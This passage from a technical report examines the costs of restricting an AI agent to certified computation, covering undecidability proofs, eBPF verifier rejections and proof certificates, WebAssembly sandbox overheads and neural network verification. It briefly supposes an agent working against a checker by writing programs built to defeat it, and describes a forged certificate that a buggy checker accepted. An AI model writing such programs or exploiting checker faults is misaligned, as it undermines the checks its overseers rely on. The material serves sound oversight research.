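### The harmless program that a checker always misses

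For any sound safety checker, we can construct a harmless program $q$ that the checker does not approve. The program contains a copy of the checker and uses it to search for a certificate that $q$ is harmless. If the search succeeds, $q$ opens the safe. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code.) If the checker had a certificate for $q$, then $q$ would find it and open the safe, so the checker would have approved a harmful program. A sound checker therefore has no certificate for $q$, and $q$ is harmless because it searches forever and never opens the safe.

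If the checker's code is $n$ bits long, $q$ is $n$ bits plus a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four small checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the four checkers certified its own $q$, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

Since this argument shows that $q$ is harmless, the checker's designers can safely add it to the approved programs. But that produces a new checker, and the same recipe gives a harmless program that the new checker misses. This process never ends, so every sound safety checker misses infinitely many harmless programs.

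The theorem guarantees that every sound checker rejects some harmless programs, but it doesn't show that any of these rejections reduces an agent's capability. The program $q$ searches forever for something that doesn't exist, and no agent needs it.

### What a time limit changes

Real programs run under time limits, and a limit makes the question answerable. If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, a checker can run it for $T$ steps in a sandbox and see whether it tries to open the safe. No checker can get the right answer faster for every program by reading the code instead.

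The proof uses a program $d_T$ that runs the checker on $d_T$ itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict is "harmless", it opens the safe, and if the verdict is "harmful", it stops. Any verdict that arrives comfortably within the limit is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore be too slow for $d_T$ to act on its verdict in time, so for large $T$ its running time on this program is at least

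$$\frac{T}{c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker and the machine. The program itself is short, since it needs only enough extra code to write down the number $T$.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time and took $T+1$ steps. The others simulated for half the limit, searched the text for the forbidden operation, tossed a coin, or used some other shortcut. Each was wrong at every limit about the program written to defeat it.

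Physical computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable too. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after $2^m$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never open it. But with only 300 bits, checking this way can take about $10^{90}$ steps. An always-correct checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

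These bounds apply to checkers that give a correct verdict on every program, and don't limit average running times. A checker can be much faster if it may leave some programs undecided. A certificate supplied with the program can also save time, because a short proof about a loop may cover a billion repetitions. Nobody has shown that short, quickly checkable certificates exist for every verdict about what a program does within a time limit. Proving that they do would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

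For an ordinary prohibition, the worst case is tolerable because the agent can run the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. If the program is harmless, the sandboxed run does the work. Sandboxing doesn't help with mindcrime, since the trial run would itself do the harm.

An agent also has to find its certificates. If it looks only for certificates up to a certain length, the search is finite, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length. Theorists study such searches through 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026),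 a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the main factor in the new algorithm's running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

which eventually grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently.

The refutation removes one theoretical reason for thinking that proof search must be slow, but it doesn't speed up any search that an agent could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use. He also notes that AI models now find proofs themselves,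 which probably matters far more to an agent that may run only certified computation. The refutation doesn't affect undecidability, because Turing's argument already allows the imagined procedure unlimited time. A faster search can only find existing certificates sooner.

### A list that contains what the agent needs

A checker doesn't have to recognise every harmless program. Let $P$ be the set of all harmless programs and $O$ the set of programs that the checker is obliged to allow, for instance because the agent's work depends on them. Pérez-Acle's condition for the set $A$ of approved programs is

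$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

so that $A$ contains everything the agent must have and nothing harmful. Whether it contains any other harmless programs doesn't matter. If the checker must always reach a verdict, $A$ has to be a set whose membership a machine can decide. If the checker may keep a program waiting indefinitely, it is enough that a machine can eventually confirm each member.

Such lists are easy to construct when the obligations are modest. Programs that load a number and return it, for example, have a form that a machine can easily recognise, and they all meet the three requirements. Working systems use much richer lists. The eBPF verifier in Linux, which admits small extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, decides membership in one such list, and proof-carrying code amounts to another. No list exists, however, if $O$ includes every harmless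 program. Making some programs optional doesn't necessarily help. If a checker must allow every harmless program from one user but may reject any program from another, the first user's programs alone make the task impossible.

In practice, the loss of capability depends on whether the computations an agent finds useful fit in a checkable list. Pérez-Acle's theorems concern programs exactly as submitted, but an agent restricted to certified programs may be able to rewrite a rejected program so that it passes, which could remove most of the loss.

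In the program that solves a puzzle and then opens the safe, the agent can replace the instruction that opens the safe with an instruction to stop. If the original program was harmless, it never reached that instruction, so the edited version does exactly the same things. The edited version contains no forbidden instruction, so even the crudest checker will approve it. The agent therefore loses almost no capability to undecidability when the harm is a single named operation. This is why a programmer can deal with memory errors by adding a line that tests each index.

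A similar edit works for confidentiality. The agent can compute its public report from a made-up secret. If the original program was compliant, the report is the same, and the part that writes it never reads the real secret. If the program also needs the real secret for private work, the agent can run it twice, once with each secret, and keep the two outputs separate. This takes about twice the computation.

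Response is different, because a sound checker for it excludes some results altogether. Let $c_1, c_2, c_3, \ldots$ be a list of all the programs that the checker approves, and define

$$g(n) = c_n(n) + 1$$

Every approved program answers every input, so a program for $g$ can too. But $g$ differs from the first approved program on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on. No approved program computes $g$, so the agent can't recover it by rewriting the program. In practice, hardly anyone would need a function built only to differ from every approved program. People also normally want an answer by some deadline, and a program with a timer can guarantee one, although the answer will sometimes be "not finished".

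The edits work because the harm corresponds to an instruction or an input that the agent can remove. No single instruction corresponds to an injury to a pedestrian or to suffering inside a computation. For harms like these, the checker's list has to come from forms of computation that people already know to be harmless. The theorems don't address whether models of human behaviour, or an AI's trials of its own successors, can take such a form, and the question remains open.

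### What the simulations measured

Pérez-Acle also measured how often small programs run into these limits. The most complete experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on a simple machine, using two storage registers and the constants 0 and 1. The sound methods certified 98.2% for safety. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6% of the resolved programs, meaning those whose true status Pérez-Acle could establish, for instance because the program stopped or returned to an earlier state. The methods made no errors. But they can certify violations as well as compliance, so these percentages may include programs certified as harmful, and the approval rates could be lower.

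Another experiment used models with so few states that an exact method can classify all of them. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 are harmless in the safety sense. A crude list that approves only models with no forbidden operation anywhere admits 71.9% of these, or about 1,330. Among the 5,153,632 models with five states, such a list admits only 47.3% of the harmless ones. For confidentiality, a list that approves only models that never publish anything admits 35.3% of the harmless models with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

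For safety, the decline occurs because larger models have more room for states that are never reached, and a model is harmless if its forbidden operation sits in such a state. The figures measure how much a lazy checker loses, and this loss seems to grow quickly with program size. A checker that follows the arrows from state to state would classify every model correctly and recover all of the loss, so undecidability is not the cause. However, following every path requires too much computation as the number of states grows.

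The largest experiment drew 2.2 million programs at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were harmful. Testing each program for 8 steps caught every harmful program of 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. Testing for 32 steps missed 0.2% of the harmful programs with 24 instructions, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. A short trial is therefore quite reliable on random programs, although it can't establish what a program does after the trial ends.

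However long the confidentiality test ran beyond 64 steps, it still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other, and the test counted the difference as a leak.

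These figures, including the 98.2%, don't measure the share of an AI's computations that a checker would approve. Pérez-Acle cautions that they don't estimate how deployed agents behave and that a different mix of programs would give different rates. A random string of instructions usually does something trivial and stops, or falls into a short loop, while an agent's programs are much longer, depend on outside data and libraries, and have a specific purpose. The harm in the experiments is also a single labelled instruction, which is the easiest kind of harm to certify as absent.

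The direction of the error isn't clear either. A cooperative agent would write programs that were easy to certify, which could push approval above the rate for random programs. An agent working against the checker could deliberately write programs like $d_T$, where the difficulty is certain to arise. The approval rate for single programs is also a poor guide to how many whole tasks an agent could finish. If a task needed 50 programs, each with an independent 98.2% chance of approval and no second attempt, the agent would finish it only about 40% of the time. If the agent could rewrite rejected programs, it might nearly always finish. Finding a meaningful rate for an AI would require collecting the programs that an agent writes for a set of jobs, submitting them to a real checker, and counting how many jobs the agent still completes.

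## Measuring the cost for ordinary programs: proofs and sandboxes

Operating systems often have to run programs from untrusted authors. To do this safely, engineers mainly either require evidence that a program is harmless before it runs or put it in a sandbox, where its mistakes damage only its own memory. Requiring evidence takes work beforehand and means rejecting some harmless programs. A sandbox accepts nearly every program but usually slows it down. Researchers have measured these drawbacks in ordinary software, though nearly always for memory errors and other harms with exact definitions.

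### Code that carries its own proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code so that users could add programs to the kernel, the core of an operating system, without slowing those programs down. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which contains the axioms that a proof may use, a precondition describing what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program, and a procedure that turns any program into a formula called the safety predicate. If the predicate is true, the program never makes a forbidden memory access. The programmer proves the predicate and attaches the proof to the code. The kernel derives the predicate from the code it receives and checks that the proof establishes it, so code altered in transit runs only if the proof still shows that it is safe.

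Suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each user has two adjacent words, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. If the tag is at address $r$ and each word takes 8 bytes, the precondition is essentially

$$\mathrm{rd}(r) \;\land\; \mathrm{rd}(r+8) \;\land\; (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r+8))$$

where $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ means that address $a$ is safe to read and $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ that it is safe to write. The procedure works backwards from the program's last instruction, adding $\mathrm{rd}(a)$ for every read and $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ for every write. If the program tests the tag before writing, the predicate asks for $\mathrm{wr}(r+8)$ only when the tag is not zero, and the precondition already grants that. If the program writes without testing, the predicate asks for $\mathrm{wr}(r+8)$ in every case, and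 no proof exists. The program might still be harmless, because this user's tag may never be zero in practice. Its author can rescue it by adding the test.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to keep. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without any safety checks. They were faster than filters made safe by any other method in the comparison, including an early form of sandboxing. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help. When it couldn't finish a proof, a programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic, which the prover stored for later proofs.

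These filters were easy cases because they had no loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Finding the right invariant can be hard. Necula and Lee considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. They noted that extra run-time checks, like the tests on array indices, would make proofs easier but slow the program.

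### A safe program that Linux rejects

The eBPF verifier admits small extensions to the Linux kernel, mainly for networking, security and monitoring. These extensions normally come without a proof, so the verifier has to find one itself. It follows every path through the program and records what it can establish about each register, the processor's slots for holding numbers. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, describes this record as the lowest and highest possible values, plus which binary digits are known. The verifier always errs towards a wider range. For instance, multiplying by a negative number used to make it discard everything it had established about the result. Shachnai and colleagues wrote a more precise multiplication rule, which Linux has adopted.

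Better rules for single operations can't fix a more basic limit, which is that the verifier keeps no record of how two registers are related. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through a program that Linux rejects for this reason. The program has an 800-byte buffer and writes two pieces of data into it, one after the other. The first takes up $u$ bytes, where $u$ is somewhere between 0 and 800. The second starts at position $u$ and may use at most the remaining $800 - u$ bytes. It therefore ends, at the latest, at

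$$u + (800 - u) = 800$$

and always fits. The verifier records that $u$ lies between 0 and 800, and separately that $800 - u$ lies between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives

$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]$$

so the write might end at byte 1,600, and the verifier rejects the program.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich built the eBPF Certificate Framework to recover programs like this one, and presented it at a systems conference in 2025. Sun, in *bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers that November, sets out the steps. When a check fails, the kernel goes back through the instructions that affected the register in question and writes down exactly what they compute, without approximating. From this it builds a formula saying that the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe. In the buffer example the formula is

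$$(0 \le u \le 800) \;\land\; (u + (800 - u) > 800)$$

If no values make the formula true, the access is safe. The kernel sends the formula to a solver, a large program that either finds such values or proves that none exist. The solver runs outside the kernel, and nobody has to trust it, because a much smaller checker inside the kernel checks its proof line by line. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty steps handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The important steps cancel $u$ against $-u$, which leaves the false statement $800 > 800$. The kernel then marks the access as safe and resumes its analysis.

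A proof can be long even when the fact is simple. In another of Sun's examples, a program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134, then branches if the number equals −136. The verifier can't rule out that branch, finds an error on it and rejects the program. The proof that the branch never runs has 715 steps and takes 17,244 bytes, for a program of about ten instructions.

Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about 3 seconds. Cai and colleagues measured check times of only 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code and solvers have more than 500,000, so running the solver outside the kernel keeps most of the complexity out of the code that has to be correct.

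### What the 79% measures

With the framework, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 safe programs that the verifier had rejected, or 79%. This is the share of false rejections that the framework repaired. It isn't the rate at which Linux rejects safe programs, because every program in the test set was a false rejection to begin with. Let $H$ be the number of harmless programs people submit, $R$ the number of those that the checker rejects, and $F$ the number of rejected ones that a repair recovers. Then

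$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{R}{H}, \qquad \text{share repaired} = \frac{F}{R} = \frac{403}{512}$$

and the share of harmless programs still lost after the repair is $(R - F)/H$. If Linux rejected 10% of safe programs, the framework would reduce the loss to about 2%. If it rejected 40%, about 8.5% would remain lost. The test gives no value for $H$.

Many of the 512 programs are also similar to one another. Sun produced false rejections by compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings, which gave 1,588 files. He then removed files as duplicates if the verifier did the same amount of work on them. Alexei Starovoitov, replying to the proposal, had tried to sort the failures and found many of them similar. Sun agreed that many had similar causes and attributed this to how he had generated them. Cai and colleagues found that the framework loaded 1,226 of the full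 1,588 files, or 77%, so removing duplicates hardly changed the result. Programs written independently by different people might give a different figure.

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from online questions, bug reports, code changes and the kernel's own tests. The program had a bug in 191 cases, and the source code was correct in the other 44, or 19%. Fixing those 44 meant changing how the compiler translated the program in 18 cases, correcting the setup in 14, and changing the verifier in only 12. So most rejections in this collection were justified. But the collection includes tests written to be rejected and leaves out every program that passed, so it can't give a false rejection rate either.

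### Rewriting a rejected program

Without the framework, a programmer whose safe program fails has to change it until it passes. For *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of several large eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made for this reason alone, then added two cases from research systems. In the largest group, 27 cases, developers divided or simplified programs that were too big for the verifier's limits. In 22, they got the compiler to produce code that the verifier could analyze, sometimes by writing machine instructions by hand. In another 15, they changed the program to help the verifier track values, and in 9 they worked around faults in the verifier. One project had to write its own versions of two standard functions.

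Most of these rewrites preserve what the program does and lose only the developers' labour, but some also lose capability. BMC, a system that speeds up a popular data store, needed only two eBPF programs in principle, but its developers had to split it into seven, and passing data between them can slow it down. They also had to limit the size of the data it could handle, because the loop that read through each message was too complex for the verifier. Linux has since raised the verifier's limits. BMC would appear as a complete success in a record of approved and rejected programs, although the approved version does less than the original design.

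AI models can do some of this rewriting. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 programs that the verifier had rejected, and counted a repair only if the new program passed the verifier and still did its job. Given the verifier's raw error log and one attempt, the models repaired between 0% and 37%. With a tool that pointed to where the program had lost the necessary proof, Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, repaired 38 programs instead of 22. GLM 5.2, the strongest of the three, repaired 52 with the same tool and a second attempt. Most agents in use today run on stronger models, which should do better. The improvement from the tool also suggests that designers can reduce the loss without approving less safe programs, by building checkers that report why they rejected a program.

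### When the checker itself is wrong

False rejections are worth tolerating only if the checker stops the harm. While trying to prove the framework's checker correct, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One bug made the checker accept certain kinds of proof step without examining them. Such steps made up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs from the original evaluation, and the buffer proof contains one.

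Another bug came from a rule about multiplication. For ordinary integers and positive $a$, $y \cdot a < x \cdot a$ holds only if $y < x$. But an 8-bit register holds only the numbers from −128 to 127, and larger results wrap around. If $y = 64$, $x = 0$ and $a = 2$, the product $64 \cdot 2$ wraps around to −128, which is less than $0 \cdot 2 = 0$, although 64 is not less than 0. The checker's rule ignored the wrap-around, so it allowed a false statement to be proved. Any statement can be proved from a false one, and Cai and colleagues used this one to forge a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for any program.

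Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can't be true. In the tests, Keel loaded exactly the same files as the faulty checker, so removing the faults excluded no programs. It also accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had rejected, and it is 1.3 times as fast. The proof assumes, but does not show, that the verifier builds the right formula and that the compiler translates Keel correctly.

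*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a proof system that would reduce this reliance on the verifier. A program would come with its loop invariants and the other facts needed for the proof, and the kernel would only check them. Early tests suggest that this works well for large programs with many paths. But the prototype so far covers only some eBPF programs, and the researchers still have to decide how the safety policy should cover the many kernel functions a program can call.

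### Confining a program instead

Software fault isolation, which dates from 1993, makes a program safe by editing it. Before the program runs, a tool changes its instructions so that every memory access falls inside a region set aside for it. In one simple version, the region has $2^k$ bytes and starts at an address $b$ that is a multiple of $2^k$, and the tool replaces each address $a$ with

$$a' = b + (a \bmod 2^k)$$

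An address already inside the region stays the same, while a stray one changes to an address inside the region, where a write can damage only the program's own data. The program with the 800-byte buffer would run correctly without any proof. A faulty program would also run, but it would spoil its own results.

WebAssembly, a low-level language that all the major browsers support, provides this kind of isolation on a large scale. Compilers translate C, C++ and other languages into it. A WebAssembly program can use only its own memory and can affect anything else only by calling functions that the surrounding software provides.

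Early tests suggested that many programs ran only about 10% slower in WebAssembly, but they used scientific routines of about 100 lines each. Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Not So Fast*, tested 15 much larger programs from a standard collection. On average these took 1.45 times as long as ordinary compiled code in the Firefox browser and 1.55 times as long in Chrome. The worst cases took 2.08 and 2.5 times as long. The slowdown varied widely between programs, as these five show:

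| Program | Ordinary code | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcf (scheduling) | 221 s | 180 s (0.81×) | 184 s (0.83×) |
| lbm (fluid flow) | 209 s | 248 s (1.19×) | 249 s (1.19×) |
| namd (molecules) | 271 s | 369 s (1.36×) | 373 s (1.38×) |
| bzip2 (compression) | 370 s | 864 s (2.34×) | 730 s (1.97×) |
| povray (image rendering) | 110 s | 275 s (2.50×) | 229 s (2.08×) |

One of the programs ran faster in the sandbox. Others slowed down partly because the browsers' compilers used the processor's registers poorly and so moved data to and from memory about twice as often. WebAssembly also adds safety checks while a program runs. Jangda and colleagues judged some causes fixable and others inherent in the design. The number of short routines running within 10% of ordinary speed rose from 7 to 13 between 2017 and 2019, so the averages for large programs have probably improved since 2019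 too.

A sandbox can also exclude programs, though for different reasons. Four programs from the standard collection would not compile to WebAssembly, and two others needed more memory to run their full inputs than WebAssembly allowed. In *Gobi*, Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2019) used WebAssembly to confine ordinary software libraries, and found that each new library needed some supporting function they had not yet written. Their sandboxed library for compressing images had an overhead of 85%, which they blamed mostly on immature tools. They thought an overhead of about 20% was achievable, and Firefox showed no visible delay on web pages at that level.

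Proof doesn't guarantee full speed either. *Safely Optimizing eBPF for Hardware and Workloads* (Zheng and Sun, October 2026) reported that, across 27 small tests, eBPF programs ran 1.7 to 2.1 times slower than the same code compiled in the ordinary way. Necula and Lee's filters had no such slowdown because they were already in machine code. eBPF programs are in a simpler language that is easier to verify, and the kernel then translates them into machine code one instruction at a time. A more sophisticated translator would produce faster code, but it would be another large program that had to be free of mistakes. Zheng and Sun's most ambitious remedy is to run ordinary compiled code and have the verifier check an eBPF simulation of it. This made applications up to 1.83 times faster.

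Proof and confinement can also be combined. Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, check at run time that a program's values stay within the limits the verifier assumed. This prevents damage even if a fault in the verifier has produced a wrong limit. The average slowdown was 1.2%, and the amount of code that has to be trusted fell by a factor of 4.5. The slowdown is probably so small because the verifier has already done most of the checking.

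### What the sandbox leaves uncertified

A sandbox limits where a program's effects can go but does not certify what happens inside it. A confined image library can still return the wrong picture, and if the surrounding software relies on it, the error spreads. A sandbox also does not protect against mindcrime.

The boundary can also be wrong. Suppose a sandbox lets a program call one outside function, which the designers intended for writing to a log. If that function accepts any file name, the program can overwrite someone's records without accessing forbidden memory. The isolation would work as designed, and the mistake would be in what the designers allowed through. Useful programs tend to need many such functions, so this risk grows as the sandbox allows more work.

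Certified eBPF programs have the same weakness. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues point out in *KRAKENGUARD* that the Linux permission to load eBPF programs is very broad. A malicious process with that permission can use eBPF to trace sensitive activity, even though the verifier has established that its programs are memory-safe. Low overheads and high approval rates for memory safety are therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost by preventing harms like spying.

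### The labour of writing proofs

The classic example of a proof for a whole system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its 8,700 lines of code correct had taken about 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, if an agent wrote a thousand lines a day, proving each day's code correct would take more than two person-years.

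The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, which is much harder than showing that it accesses only its own memory. The eBPF verifier needs no human proof, and solvers find the framework's proofs automatically. The labour therefore depends heavily on how much the certificate has to establish. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, takes an intermediate approach in which the programmer adds notes to an eBPF program to help a tool verify it. Writing the notes takes work, but it can replace repeated rewriting of the program.

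AI has changed how much work the harder kind of proof takes. Like seL4's guarantees, Keel's connect working C code to a precise description of what it should do. The proof of this connection is 52,398 lines long, and another 12,863 lines prove that the checker never uses too much time or memory. Cai and colleagues chose the goals, the design and the theorems, and used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, checked every line. Once the main proof existed, extending it took little work. The team added 13 new rules, with a median of 35 lines each, without changing any of the checker's functions.

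AI can also speed up the search for faults. Khalili and Cauli (2026), in *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier*, combined an AI agent with three free verification tools to examine an eBPF verifier used in networking software. They wanted to prove a basic property, that the minimum value the verifier records for a number never exceeds the maximum. The agent wrote the test programs, ran the tools, explained the failures and proposed repairs. It produced its first results in about three hours and found more than 15 bugs across 27 functions.

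In one of those bugs, the agent found that a certain division could crash the verifier, and it proposed a careful repair. But the code was analysing division with negative numbers, which this version of eBPF doesn't have. The repair would have satisfied the property but left a verifier that did not match how programs run. Khalili and Cauli had asked only about the property, and it still took someone who knew the system to notice the larger error.

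*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes writing large proofs for such systems as highly manual. Keel is also a favourable case, because it is fairly small and verification specialists wrote it. But it does show that 20 person-years is no longer a sensible estimate for a proof of a few thousand lines. People still have to choose what to prove.

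### Measuring the costs separately

No single number from these studies can stand for the cost of certification, partly because designers can trade one cost for another. Adding run-time checks reduces rejections and makes programs slower, and more labour reduces rejections without any slowdown. A useful test would record each cost separately for the same set of jobs:

1. Collect the programs that an unrestricted agent writes for those jobs, including the ones that no checker would approve. Establish which are harmless by some method other than the checker under test, such as expert review or a much slower analysis, and report separately any that remain uncertain. Add some programs known to be harmful, to confirm that the checker stops them.
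2. Submit the harmless programs unchanged, with a fixed compiler, checker version and time limit. The share that the checker does not approve is the false rejection rate.
3. Let the agent revise each rejected program within a fixed budget. Record the tokens and human hours it takes, and test whether the approved version still does the whole job. A version that handles less data, like BMC's, should count as a partial loss.
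4. For each approved program, record how long it takes to find the proof and how long it takes to check it. Record separately the work of building the checker and writing the safety policy, which many programs share.
5. Run each approved program and its unrestricted original on the same machine with the same inputs. Report the spread of slowdowns as well as the average.

The costs can then be combined for a particular use. Suppose the unrestricted program takes $t$ seconds and runs $k$ times. If rewriting, proving and checking take $F$ seconds altogether, and the approved version takes $s$ times as long to run, then

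$$\text{overhead} = s + \frac{F}{k\,t}$$

If a proof needs 10 seconds of preparation and causes no slowdown, then $F = 10$ and $s = 1$. For a program that takes a millisecond and runs once, the overhead is a factor of about 10,000. If the same program runs a million times, as a packet filter easily might, the factor is 1.01. A sandbox with a slowdown of 1.5 and no preparation takes less time overall than the proof until the program's total unrestricted running time reaches 20 seconds.

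Most published figures come from programs that people write once and run very often, which favours proof. Agents write many short programs and run them once. For those, a sandbox would usually add less overhead than a proof, if it can contain the harm. If it can't, the agent needs a new proof for almost every program, unless it can build its programs from parts that already have proofs.

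## Certifying the inside of a neural network

Much of an agent's computation happens inside the neural network that writes its programs, and a strict certified-only rule would cover that computation too. Ruling out memory errors there is easy, because the network does the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a short proof about one pass covers all the others. Undecidability isn't an obstacle either, because a single pass always finishes. Certification becomes difficult for harms that depend on what the numbers mean.

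Programmers write each line of an ordinary program for a reason, such as to store a length or guard a write, and a verifier can often use that reason. Nobody assigns a purpose to any of a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next. Training adjusts all of them a little at a time to reduce errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A single concept usually involves many neurons, and each of those neurons also takes part in unrelated work. A network has no single harmful instruction that a programmer could delete to make it safe, as they could in an ordinary program.

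Researchers have got further by proving narrower facts about networks, or by training networks that are easier to analyse.

### Proving limits on a network's output

A formal verifier tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. Most verifiers rely on *bound propagation*, which calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer, through to the output.

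Suppose a network turns the position of a lever, $x$, into the speed of a motor, $y$. The lever moves between −1 and 1, and a speed above 1.5 would damage the motor. The network has two hidden neurons, each of which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs 0 otherwise:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Each neuron can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the two ranges gives

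$$[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]$$

so the speed might be 2, and the verifier doesn't approve the network. But the network is harmless. Whenever one neuron is on, the other is off, so the speed never exceeds 1. The separate ranges lose this connection, just as they did for the 800-byte buffer that Linux rejects.

One remedy is to split the problem. While $x$ is between −1 and 0 the first neuron is always off, and while $x$ is between 0 and 1 the second is always off. On each half, the verifier finds that $y$ is at most 1. The other remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed range. Over the whole travel of the lever,

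$$h_1 \le \frac{1 + x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1 - x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad y \le 1$$

The $x$ cancels, and the network passes without any splitting.

In deeper networks the lines fit less well, the errors build up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complete version of this problem is NP-complete for common networks, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A verifier with a time limit will therefore return "unknown" for some harmless networks.

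Better methods recover many of these. In the latest annual competition for such tools, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A deliberately simple entry, which tried some attacks and then propagated bounds without splitting, proved only 544. The simple tool had results on 17 sets of problems and the winner on 24, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but much of it probably comes from the method. The second-placed tool proved 1,947 properties. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI is reducing the work of building checkers as well as writing proofs.

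The winner's 94% applies to a selected set of problems, not to networks in general. The people who propose the problems often leave out those that simple bound propagation can already prove, and they choose networks that today's tools have some chance of handling. How a network is written also affects how hard it is to certify. One set of problems comes from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same thing but has more neurons that could be on or off, which makes the proof harder. An agent choosing between equivalent networks could pick the one that is easier to certify.

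The networks are also tiny by current standards. The smallest has about 100 parameters and encodes a logic puzzle. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but only 18 problems use it, and in some of those only one pixel may change. Language models are transformers, and the two stand-alone transformers in the competition have about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly in a simple ten-class test. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues discuss this problem under the heading "Verified Models Are Not Real Models" and contrast such networks with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a million times as many as the competition's transformers.

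A tool that reports a proof usually supplies no certificate, meaning evidence that a small trusted program could check. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, although the organisers want to move in that direction. Tools do make mistakes, and Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner.

Someone also has to state the property to be proved, which is simple for a motor, but Dolcetti and colleagues observe that it is much harder for a model that generates text. One group of competition problems works around this difficulty with a small classifier. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, such as questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot and questions that don't. The verifier proves that every list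 within a box gets the same class. The box contains the rewordings that the researchers generated, but another rewording might fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Networks trained to be stable

Most of the competition's image problems are about *robustness*, the property that a small change to an input leaves the network's answer unchanged. Ordinary image classifiers often lack it, so changes too small to see can alter their answers. A robustness proof normally covers one image and its close neighbours, so an agent would need a new proof for every input, which would be very slow with the methods above.

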